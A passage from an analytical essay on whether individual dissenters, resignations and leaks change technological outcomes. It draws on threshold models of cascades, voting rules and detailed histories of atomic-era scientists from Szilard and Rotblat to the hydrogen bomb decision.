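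Chance can also decide whether a cascade happens. Suppose crowds of 100 gather at random from a city whose people have thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%. About 37% of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% will contain exactly one person willing to start but nobody ready to follow, so in about half the crowds at most one person will riot. Likewise, two laboratories whose staff hold similar opinions could respond very differently to the same scandal.

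### Why sudden reversals surprise everyone

In Granovetter's example, people can see what others are doing. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) asks what happens when they also hide what they think. It distinguishes the private preference people would express in a secret ballot from the public preference they show others. In Kuran's model, each person weighs the rewards of appearing loyal against the rewards of joining the opposition and the relief of no longer pretending. Joining becomes more rewarding as more people do it. A government that most people privately dislike can look secure for years because each critic is waiting for the others.

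One of Kuran's graphs shows a society with no visible opposition. If an event convinces people that more than 20% of the public (counting influential people more heavily) supports the opposition, more people join until everyone has. If they believe the share is lower, support falls back to zero. In another example, the threshold is 50%, and support that passes it settles at 80%. Kuran measured what he called revolutionary potential by subtracting the threshold from the final level of support, which gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the first society and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the second. An observer could not tell the two societies apart beforehand, since public opposition is zero in both.

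Iran is Kuran's most detailed case. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure, but he fell 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, publicly predicted victory but told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, his aides were still looking for somewhere he could live after his permission to stay in France ran out the following April. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) explains the 1989 collapse of communist rule in eastern Europe in the same way. People had hidden their dislike of their governments and so misled one another about the chances of a successful uprising.

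In Kuran's model, growing discontent can prepare a revolution but cannot start one unless people also change what they expect of others. An insider who speaks out can therefore have influence without persuading anybody, because colleagues who already share her doubts learn that they are not alone. Her influence is greater if she is senior. Kuran wrote that a lieutenant stationed in the capital carries more weight than a peasant in a remote region.

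After a reversal, the outcome looks inevitable because people who had kept quiet now describe their old grievances. Some of them may only be pretending to have opposed the losing side. Many of the Shah's supporters moved to Khomeini's side as his victory became more likely, so a nearly unanimous reversal is weak evidence that nearly everyone changed their mind.

The same resignation can therefore have very different effects. If an engineer leaves a laboratory where many colleagues were almost ready to go, the project may collapse. If she leaves one where most are content, or where nobody hears that she has left, the project may continue while her manager looks for a replacement. Her reasons and courage could be the same in both cases, so the outcome is weak evidence of either.

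### Where these models can mislead

Banzhaf's figure of 31% for a board of six assumes that members vote independently, but directors of the same company often share advisers, friends and financial interests. Suppose a common pressure is equally likely to make the other five members each 90% likely to vote yes or each 10% likely. Each still votes yes half the time overall, but the chance that the sixth member decides the outcome under the four-vote rule falls from 31% to 4%. If all six must agree, her chance rises from 3% to 30%, because the other five more often vote yes together. Defenders of the index reply that it is meant for judging a rule before anyone knows how the members will lean. That is a reasonable use, but the 31% is little help in judging a particular board in the middle of a crisis.

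Cascades raise a similar difficulty. Max Weber observed that when people in a street open their umbrellas at the same moment, they are usually responding to the rain, not to one another. A hundred employees who sign a letter in one afternoon may be following the first few signatories, or they may all be reacting to the same alarming email, in which case removing the first signatory would change very little. Granovetter answered that most such behaviour mixes the two, and that his model is useless only where hardly anyone pays attention to what others do.

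Thresholds are also hard to measure before people act. Researchers can infer them afterwards from the order in which people joined, but this explains nothing, since any sequence of events fits some set of thresholds. Granovetter described David Dozier's attempt to do better, which studied when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. Dozier related the women's thresholds to their personal characteristics in 18 villages, then used the results to predict what happened in the other 5. The predictions beat ordinary methods only when those characteristics explained more than about half of the variation in thresholds, and Dozier could not have measured some of the characteristics in advance.

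The sociologist Opp criticised Susanne Lohmann's formal model of the East German protests, which differs from Kuran's, for unrealistic assumptions and a lack of data. Survey evidence is another reason for caution about Kuran's model. The model leaves out any hope of affecting the outcome, because it assumes that one person among millions has almost no influence. But surveys from 1990 suggest that the protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime. If that hope helped to bring people into the streets, the model omits something important. The omission is more serious for a board of six, where each member can reasonably expect to affect the outcome.

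The most serious objection to the third view is that powerful people can override or rewrite the rules. Tsebelis himself expects that a military regime may replace a presidential system that cannot resolve its problems. In a milder version of this, people with leverage in a company, meaning control of something it cannot do without, such as its staff, money or computing power, can sometimes reverse a decision that the rules gave them no part in. Altman's return to OpenAI within a week of the vote to remove him is hard to explain from the board's voting rule alone.

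One reply is to count everyone with leverage as a veto player, much as Tsebelis counts coalition parties. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because after any dispute one can say that whoever won must have had a veto. A fair test would require listing, before the dispute, who could stop the decision and how. Even that may be difficult when the staff hold the leverage, because one employee who threatens to leave has very little, and nobody knows how much the staff have together until they see how many will go.

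## Atomic scientists who broke ranks, 1939–1950

The physicists who made the atomic bomb possible understood the weapon better than anyone in government, but few of them had formal authority over it. If one of them refused a task, someone else could usually do it. Between 1939 and 1950, one group published results that a colleague had begged them to withhold, one physicist resigned, at least two people spied and seventy signed a petition. If individuals decide how such technologies develop, some of these acts should have changed the course of the bomb, whereas if circumstances decide, none should have changed it much. If rules decide, one scientist could spoil a restraint that required everyone's cooperation, but could not stop work that needed only some of the scientists.

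### The neutron count

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split, or fission, releases more than one neutron on average, those neutrons can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had imagined such a reaction in 1933 and took out a secret British patent on it a year later. By January 1939 he was unemployed in New York, trying to persuade physicists in America, Britain and France to keep any evidence of such neutrons secret from Germany.

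Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" to Leo Szilard's warning that uranium might sustain a chain reaction. Szilard recalled in *America 1938 through November 1940* that Fermi considered the possibility remote, at ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote a tentative first letter to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led a research group in Paris. He called the letter a precaution, mentioned the danger of bombs in the hands of "certain governments", and promised a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable. The historian Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that the French concluded the Americans had probably dropped the idea.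 In mid-March the French reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

Szilard and Walter Zinn had detected the same neutrons at Columbia on 3 March. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed but gave way to the majority. When he heard about the French note, he wanted to publish everything. Szilard objected that the crucial figure, the average number of neutrons per fission, was still secret. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the department.

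On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to a friend in Joliot's group. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. The physicists would share their manuscripts with cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised their support, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future results. The French replied that the plan was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work concerned a few delayed neutrons and was harmless. In his final cable, sent by 7 April, Joliot favoured publishing, and on 22 April *Nature* printed his group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission.

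Pegram decided to publish too, partly because Rabi mistakenly believed the secret was out. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew Columbia's results, but it was Szilard who had told the man, after making him promise to keep quiet.

Weart found that the French estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Weart is less sure about the Soviet Union. Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *New report* (2015), MIRI's summary of her conclusions, states flatly that the publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

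The French estimate of neutrons per fission was also too high. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Joliot had found 3.5, whereas the accepted figure is 2.5. Columbia's estimate was about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Governments that had seen only the American figure might have been slower to act.

Joliot was probably pivotal, since most of the others whose help Szilard needed had agreed. It is harder to say whether he was replaceable. Weart thinks only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this difficult experiment in early March, but everyone knew about fission, and German or Soviet physicists would presumably have measured the neutrons before long. Joliot made much the same point to Szilard on 19 April, when he accepted an agreement in principle but thought it had to cover every laboratory likely to work on the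 question. The effect on Germany had no lasting importance, because the German programme fell far behind the American one for reasons that MIRI considers unrelated.

Joliot's reasons also make it doubtful that his character decided the matter. He believed in open science, but his group also feared being beaten to publication and then struggling to raise money for nuclear power. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Most people in his position would probably have refused. Weart suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. If so, Fermi's silence on the subject in February may have mattered as much as Joliot's refusal in April.

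### Secrecy at the second attempt

In July 1939 Szilard told Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might still form "a sort of second line of defense". The most valuable secret turned out to be that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which Fermi and Herbert Anderson found in the spring of 1940. The kind of reactor they had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but Pegram eventually asked him to keep it secret.

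German scientists measured carbon later that year and wrongly concluded that it absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which was used in the Nagasaki bomb.

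In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards plutonium without noticing its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin who had long discussed secrecy with Szilard, had just joined a committee of the National Research Council. On his own initiative he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks his committee was deciding what American scientists could publish about fission. The government took no part. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

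The German invasion of France probably did more than Breit's eloquence to change the minds of scientists like Lawrence. Breit also had an easier task than Szilard had in 1939, because he needed the cooperation of a few editors rather than every laboratory in several countries, and scientists in France, Britain and Germany had already stopped publishing on fission when war broke out. Others were working on similar schemes and might well have succeeded if Breit had done nothing.

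In Wellerstein's account to Grace, the physicists' self-censorship in this second campaign gradually became government secrecy and then, by 1943, military secrecy. The people who started it had expected it to be temporary.

### Rotblat's resignation

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project with the British team because he feared a German bomb. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Niels Bohr also warned Rotblat of a nuclear arms race. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

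The first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico less than seven months after Rotblat left. He was not pivotal, since there were plenty of other physicists to carry on, and nobody has shown that his departure delayed the bomb. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason as he had, but they stayed and told him why. Many wanted to see whether the calculations were right, some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others were afraid for their careers.

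Joseph Rotblat's resignation could have had much effect only if others had followed him, and the security rules made that unlikely. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons. Rotblat and James Chadwick, the head of the British team, agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. Colleagues who might have followed him would therefore have thought he was leaving for family reasons. We can't tell how many would have left if they had known the truth.

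Rotblat's motives may also have been more mixed than the usual account suggests. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the project partly pushed him out. Groves and the British were in a dispute over French scientists working with the British who wanted to return to Paris and see Joliot, by then a known communist. Chadwick therefore had reason to remove non-British members from his team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. If Brown is right, Rotblat might have had to leave regardless of his views on the bomb. His objections could still have been sincere, though he stayed for about eight months after Groves's remark.

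Rotblat's influence came later. In 1955 he and Joliot-Curie signed Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's manifesto against nuclear war. Rotblat then helped organise the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*.

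*Unarmed Forces*, a Physics Today review of a book by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, says he makes a powerful case that such networks influenced Soviet and American policy, and singles out his account of the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Their effect on any particular treaty is difficult to establish. In a discussion of the online essay *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, its author suggests that scientists' talks may have been necessary for the Soviet side to propose broad limits on missile defences, but doubts that Pugwash was necessary for the resulting treaty, since ordinary bargaining might have produced the same result. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, points out that the conferences were private, which makes their influence hard to trace.

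It is also unclear how much of this depended on his resignation. At Pugwash, Rotblat met former Manhattan Project colleagues who had stayed to finish the bomb, so scientists evidently did not need to have left early to take part. According to Wellerstein, the story of his departure apparently did not become public until 1985, when Pugwash was nearly thirty years old. His decades of organising probably mattered more than the resignation that made him famous.

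### Seventy signatures

In 1939 Szilard urged the American government to work on uranium, but by the spring of 1945 he was trying to prevent the use of the bomb against Japan. He reversed his position without leaving the project. Other scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where he worked, also had doubts. Germany's defeat prompted many of these changes because it removed the main reason for building the weapon.

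The Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, had already recommended using the bomb without warning. *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, traces the Chicago scientists' protest to a 2 June briefing on the committee's findings. Nine days later, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) called for an international agreement to prevent an arms race and for the United States to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan. It also argued that if a race was inevitable, America should delay its start for as long as possible to increase its lead (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

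Four scientists advised the committee on such questions: Fermi, Compton, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee* said that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. Stimson may never have seen the Franck report.

Szilard turned to a petition. In the 3 July version, he asked President Harry Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it, but he never submitted that version and softened the text to attract more support. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), the final version of 17 July, opposed using the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed public terms of surrender. Szilard and 69 others signed it, many of them in junior posts.

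The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how officials contained Szilard's petition. At Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, the petition was spreading quickly when military authorities stopped it. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Teller out of circulating it. Groves insisted that Szilard use official channels, so the petition went from Szilard to the physicist Arthur Compton, then to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

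Each man in this chain could have slowed the petition or let it through, but probably none of them could have prevented the bombing. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, recalled that Stimson never really wavered in his belief that the United States should use the bomb. The petition's softened wording made it even less likely to succeed. On 26 July the Allies publicly demanded Japan's surrender and listed terms, without mentioning the atomic bomb or the emperor's future, and Japan's prime minister dismissed the demand. Truman could have read the petition and decided that he had met its main condition. Szilard's first version did not allow that conclusion, but it had fewer signatures.

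### Fuchs and Hall

Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, spied for the Soviet Union without knowing about each other. Fuchs, a German-born communist, had come with the British team, and Hall, an American, had joined the laboratory at 18. In October 1944 Hall approached Soviet contacts in New York and told them about implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction begins. Fuchs passed on research into separating uranium, and in June 1945 he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, in the last days of the debate in Washington over the hydrogen bomb.

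Historians still disagree about how much time the spies saved. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that Fuchs and three others, not including Hall, had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that espionage had saved one to two years, but he also argued that the supply of uranium, which was needed to make plutonium for the bomb, did more than anything else to set the pace. Soviet officials suspected a trick and made their scientists check the stolen information, which reduced the time saved. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design. This suggests that its physicists were not far behind, although by then they had learned a good deal from building the copy.

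Hall was probably not pivotal, because Fuchs supplied a fuller account of the same weapon. Fuchs is more likely to have been pivotal, but if he had stayed loyal, Soviet scientists would still have known about implosion from Hall. Each man's report also made the other's more believable, so the two together may have mattered more than their separate contributions suggest. They sped up the Soviet bomb, which the Soviet Union was already determined to build. Neither man seems to have been responding to a pressure that would have moved most of his colleagues. Fuchs acted from communist conviction, and Hall said he feared an American monopoly of the bomb.

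Still, the project involved so many people that someone was likely to talk even if nearly everyone was loyal. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse, although the spies did not think their actions were a mistake.

### Spoiling a restraint and stopping the work

Joliot and Fuchs fit the prediction that one person can spoil a restraint that depends on everyone, but both mainly affected timing. The number of people a restraint depends on can also change. In early 1939, Szilard needed the agreement of rival laboratories in several countries. A year later, keeping the correct carbon figure from the Germans depended on a few people at Columbia staying quiet and on the Germans getting their own measurement wrong. Secrecy worked best for results that few people had and that others could not easily reproduce.

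The evidence that one person could not stop the work is weaker than it looks, because the people who tried had little authority. Rotblat had no vote on whether the project continued, and the petitioners could not get their letter to the man who made the decision.

Wellerstein calls Vannevar Bush, who ran American defence research, probably the most important single person in getting the bomb project started. In 1941 British scientists reported that the United States could probably build a bomb, but the chairman of the American uranium committee did not share the report, which might have delayed the work for a long time. A British emissary crossed the Atlantic, found out what had happened and convinced Bush, who took control of the research and by late 1942 had pushed it into production. Wellerstein thinks these events mattered far more than the letter about uranium that Szilard and Einstein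 sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, and he doubts that the bomb would have come much later without that letter.

The chairman's silence failed because other people could bypass him. Bush would have been harder to bypass. In Wellerstein's view, he was the only person with both the power and the will to turn a small research effort into a programme to make bombs. Ord (2022), in a study of lessons from the atomic bomb, warns that such a complex process might not turn out the same way twice. If Bush had lost faith in the project in 1942, it might have stalled for months, or Roosevelt might have replaced him within weeks. Bush never did, so the wartime project offers no example of someone with that much authority changing his mind.

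## The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1955: did changes of mind lead or follow?

Many of the physicists who had built the atomic bomb changed their minds about the hydrogen bomb, some more than once. Unlike Rotblat and the Chicago petitioners, several now sat on a committee whose advice the government usually took. Their reversals may have affected whether or when the United States got the weapon, or may only have followed events that were changing policy anyway. It also matters whose consent the government needed, because that changed midway through the dispute.

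A hydrogen bomb gets its energy by fusing light nuclei. Fusion takes so much heat that the bomb's designers needed an atomic bomb to start it. More fuel makes a bigger explosion, with no obvious upper limit. Physicists called the proposed weapon the Super.

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989) shows that leading physicists had been changing their minds about the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, for years before 1949. Oppenheimer and Fermi both recommended it in 1944. In September 1945, weeks after Hiroshima, they sat on a panel that advised against it. Arthur Compton, another member, wrote that the panel would prefer defeat in war to a victory won with such a weapon. After talks with the Soviet Union on international control of atomic energy failed, Fermi proposed resuming the work in early 1947, Oppenheimer uneasily went along, and Compton later agreed too. These shifts followed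 events closely, but little depended on them. By Edward Teller's count, only three senior physicists worked on the Super between 1947 and 1949, for a combined total of about eleven months.

### The advisers' weekend

In September 1949 an American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test. The History channel's *Strauss Champions U.S. Hydrogen Bomb Development* gives Lewis Strauss some credit for the discovery because he had urged the Pentagon to set up the monitoring system. Strauss was one of five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the American nuclear programme. On 5 October he wrote a memorandum proposing an effort on the Super comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the atomic bomb. He took it to Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, and to an official who passed it to President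 Truman. He also asked the Commission to consult its General Advisory Committee.

Oppenheimer chaired the nine-member committee, which could only advise. But the Commission had almost always followed its technical advice, as the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982.

On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow committee member, that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon." Conant had already told him that the Super would be built "over my dead body." When the committee met a week later, Conant opposed the weapon on moral grounds. On Saturday Fermi still thought the country had to explore it, and Isidor Rabi expected the government to go ahead. By Sunday all eight members present opposed an all-out effort. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written that he could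 not bring himself to oppose the work.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed the hydrogen bomb even though its members gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years. Six of them, including Conant and Oppenheimer, signed an annex stating that "a super bomb should never be produced" and warning that it might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that if the Soviet Union used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with atomic bombs.

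In a separate annex, Fermi and Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light," but they wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought inspectors would be unnecessary because existing instruments would probably detect a test. Galison and Bernstein regard this proposal as a middle way between the two camps. They also point out that a conditional pledge implied America would need the Super if the Soviets built one, and that Fermi and Rabi never explained why.

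Lee DuBridge, another of the six, later added an economic argument. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so 1,000 times the energy would destroy only about 100 times the area. DuBridge thought thirty atomic bombs could do as much as one Super against any realistic target. One Super would use material and reactor time that could otherwise produce eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would be only two to three times cheaper than atomic bombs per square mile destroyed.

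Conant was probably pivotal within the committee. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, told him that without his firmness the members might well have favoured the Super. Oppenheimer also credited Conant with his own change of mind, and years later suggested that going along with him had been a mistake. Bundy, however, suspects that Oppenheimer was so disgusted by the lobbying of Strauss, Teller and Ernest Lawrence that he moved to total opposition, which was harder to defend than the Fermi–Rabi proposal.

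### Five votes, then one

The Commission normally consulted the Defense Department and then decided for itself whether to develop a new type of weapon. But the commissioners thought the implications of this one too great to decide alone, and referred the question to Truman on 9 November in a memorandum later published as *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman* (Lilienthal, 1949). They were split three to two. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth recommended against developing the Super. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, then develop the weapon if that failed and the military agreed.

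If the Commission had kept the decision, any one of the three opponents could have reversed it by switching sides, but none of the five commissioners could do so once the decision was Truman's. Even if the Commission had kept it, the opponents' position might not have lasted long. McMahon was planning to bring the matter before his committee within weeks, and Truman could have stepped in. Smyth had argued in November that a decision against the Super would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed, but in late January he hinted to McMahon's committee that he might now support the weapon. Pike said he did not know what he thought.

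Strauss kept lobbying. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), he argued that a Soviet project might already be well along and that "a government of atheists" would not give it up on moral grounds. He also reminded Truman that some of the advisers now opposed to the weapon had recommended research on it in 1945. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the Secretary of Defense that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. Most of the committee's members, meanwhile, had gone home, which Rabi later regretted.

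Strauss believed that his October memorandum had started the debate. He may have been right about the order of events, but someone else would soon have put the question to Truman. Lawrence and two colleagues at Berkeley had taken up the Super independently, and McMahon's committee had already listed an all-out effort among its proposals in September.

Truman asked three officials to advise him: Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Johnson supported the weapon and Lilienthal opposed it, so Acheson had the swing vote on a committee that again could only recommend. Acheson consulted Oppenheimer and Conant, but he did not see how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. By 19 January Truman had read a paper from the Joint Chiefs, decided it made sense and let Acheson know he wanted a report soon.

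Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal agreed on their advice on 31 January 1950. Acheson satisfied Johnson by removing a paragraph that would have explicitly postponed any decision on production, and satisfied Lilienthal by adding a review of military and foreign policy. The three then met Truman for seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and when everyone nodded he said, "we have no choice." That afternoon Truman announced only that he had told the Commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950).

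Lilienthal had hoped the policy review would delay a decision. Instead, the review produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which became a founding statement of American Cold War policy. In March, partly because of Fuchs's confession, Truman secretly ordered preparations for production, although nobody yet knew how to make the bomb work.

Only Truman had the formal authority to change the result. Acheson is the next most plausible person to have changed it, because he began without a fixed opinion and had Truman's trust. Galison and Bernstein call the decision "virtually inevitable," but one of their reasons is Truman's respect for Acheson's analysis. If Acheson had sided with Lilienthal, Truman would have had a divided report, an impatient Congress and unanimous military chiefs. He would probably have gone ahead anyway, perhaps after another attempt at negotiation.

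Secrecy also protected the decision. Truman had forbidden officials and scientific advisers to discuss the Super in public, so the eight committee members could not use their reputations to win public support, though they might have found some. At the end of January, Americans were almost evenly divided on whether to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union before going ahead. By March, 68 per cent wanted to try and 23 per cent did not, although most expected the attempt to fail. When Lilienthal told the committee that Truman had decided and that they still could not talk about it, some members asked whether they should resign, and he urged them to stay.

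### Bethe refuses, then returns

Truman could order the bomb, but he needed physicists to design it, which gave scientists leverage even though they had lost the argument. The commissioners had warned him that an all-out programme would need scientists' support and that he might not get it.

Teller, the Super's most persistent advocate, particularly wanted to recruit Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. In October 1949 Bethe seriously considered joining. He then had a long talk with Victor Weisskopf about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. They agreed that even if their side won, the world that remained would not be the one they wanted to preserve, and Bethe stayed out. After Truman's announcement, he and eleven other physicists called on the United States to pledge never to use the weapon first. Bethe told Norris Bradbury, the Los Alamos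 director, that he would have nothing to do with the Super but might reconsider if war broke out.

Others were reluctant too. Bradbury reported that Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'" and that Julian Schwinger would not come as things stood. Bradbury wanted Oppenheimer to be more than neutral. Teller complained that the advisers' attitude was seriously hindering recruiting. He said that a man like Conant or Oppenheimer could do a great deal of good or harm informally.

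The Korean War began in June 1950, and Chinese troops entered it that autumn. Bethe then agreed to advise the project, though he hoped the bomb would prove impossible. In a 1968 interview, he also said that somebody else would have done the work if he had not, and that he thought he might do more for disarmament from inside Los Alamos. He was not entirely comfortable with this reasoning and sometimes wished he had been a more consistent idealist.

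It is hard to say how much the refusals delayed the work. Los Alamos was short of theorists in the spring of 1950, but its main problem was the lack of a workable idea. More good physicists might have found one sooner, or might have shown sooner that the existing idea was hopeless and given the opponents a better argument for stopping.

### The idea of 1951

In the early design, the fuel would lose heat faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out. Adding tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, would make the fuel easier to ignite, but tritium was very hard to produce and took up reactor capacity that could otherwise make material for atomic bombs. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues found that the problem was worse than they had expected. Ulam recalled that the news once drove Teller to tears, while Oppenheimer seemed rather glad.

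In early 1951 Teller and Ulam devised a different approach that would let a small atomic explosion ignite a fusion explosion of almost any size. That June Oppenheimer chaired a meeting at Princeton where Teller presented the idea, and the advisers and officials there supported it. On 1 November 1952 the United States tested a device with a yield of 10 megatons, roughly 1,000 times that of the first atomic bombs.

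Oppenheimer explained his reversal at a government hearing in 1954. He said the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so one could also argue that the country should not want the weapon even if it could have it. The 1951 programme was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue against it on technical grounds. The remaining question was what to do with the bomb once they had it. He thought scientists generally build what is "technically sweet" and argue about its use afterwards.

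This account fits poorly with the majority annex Oppenheimer signed in 1949, which said that nobody should ever produce the weapon. A better design made a weapon of genocide more likely without making it more acceptable. He also had a reason to emphasise the technical side, because his opposition to the bomb was one of the charges against him at the hearing. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that he admitted under cross-examination that the annex had opposed the programme itself, not just a crash programme.

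Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* attributes the reversal largely to his belief that the Soviets would eventually build the weapon. That belief may explain why he was willing to accept it, but not the timing, since he and his colleagues had already considered a Soviet Super in 1949. The 1951 idea explains the timing better.

The programme no longer needed his permission. His support probably made recruiting easier and deprived any remaining opponents of their best-known ally. Even Vannevar Bush, who had pushed the atomic bomb into production a decade earlier, could do little by then. In early 1952 he argued privately that the first test of a true hydrogen bomb would end the last chance to ban it. He took this argument as far as Acheson, who would not try to change the plan.

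### Teller's testimony

By 1954 Strauss was chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and a three-man board was considering whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. Bethe, Rabi and many other well-known scientists testified for him. Teller said he did not think Oppenheimer was disloyal, but he would feel "more secure" if public matters were in other hands. Teller still fully supported the weapons programme, but he had broken with his colleagues, and many of them shunned him for years.

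The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer. The commissioners then withdrew his clearance by four votes to one, with Smyth dissenting, the day before it was due to expire. Teller had no vote, and the result would have been the same if any one of the four commissioners in the majority had switched sides. Teller's testimony carried unusual weight because he knew both Oppenheimer and the bomb well, but Luis Alvarez and the chemist Wendell Latimer, both from Berkeley, also testified against Oppenheimer's judgement. If Teller had defended Oppenheimer, one member of the board might have hesitated, but the Commission could still have reached the same result under Strauss.

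The outcome had no effect on the hydrogen bomb, which the United States had already tested in 1952, the year Oppenheimer left the advisory committee. But the outcome probably affected later advisers. Gordon Gray, the board's chairman, wrote that anyone advising on such matters should have "a genuine conviction" that the country needed the strongest possible offensive forces. Bundy remarks that President Eisenhower would not have met this requirement.

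In 1949 the Commission asked eight people for their frank opinion, and five years later government lawyers questioned one of them about what he had written. Advisers who remembered this had good reason to leave moral objections out of their reports or to decline appointments. Nobody can know how many objections people withheld, but Gray's standard and the Commission's ruling probably did more to discourage them than Teller's testimony did.

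### What a delay would have cost

Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked in *The Advisors* (1976) what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He gave a shorter version in a magazine article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. York assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and that the United States would have kept improving its atomic bombs.

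In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. It yielded a few hundred kilotons, probably less than an ordinary atomic bomb of 500 kilotons that the United States had tested the previous November. York did not count it as a true hydrogen bomb, because it could not be scaled up as the American device could. The first Soviet test he did count, in November 1955, yielded a few megatons.

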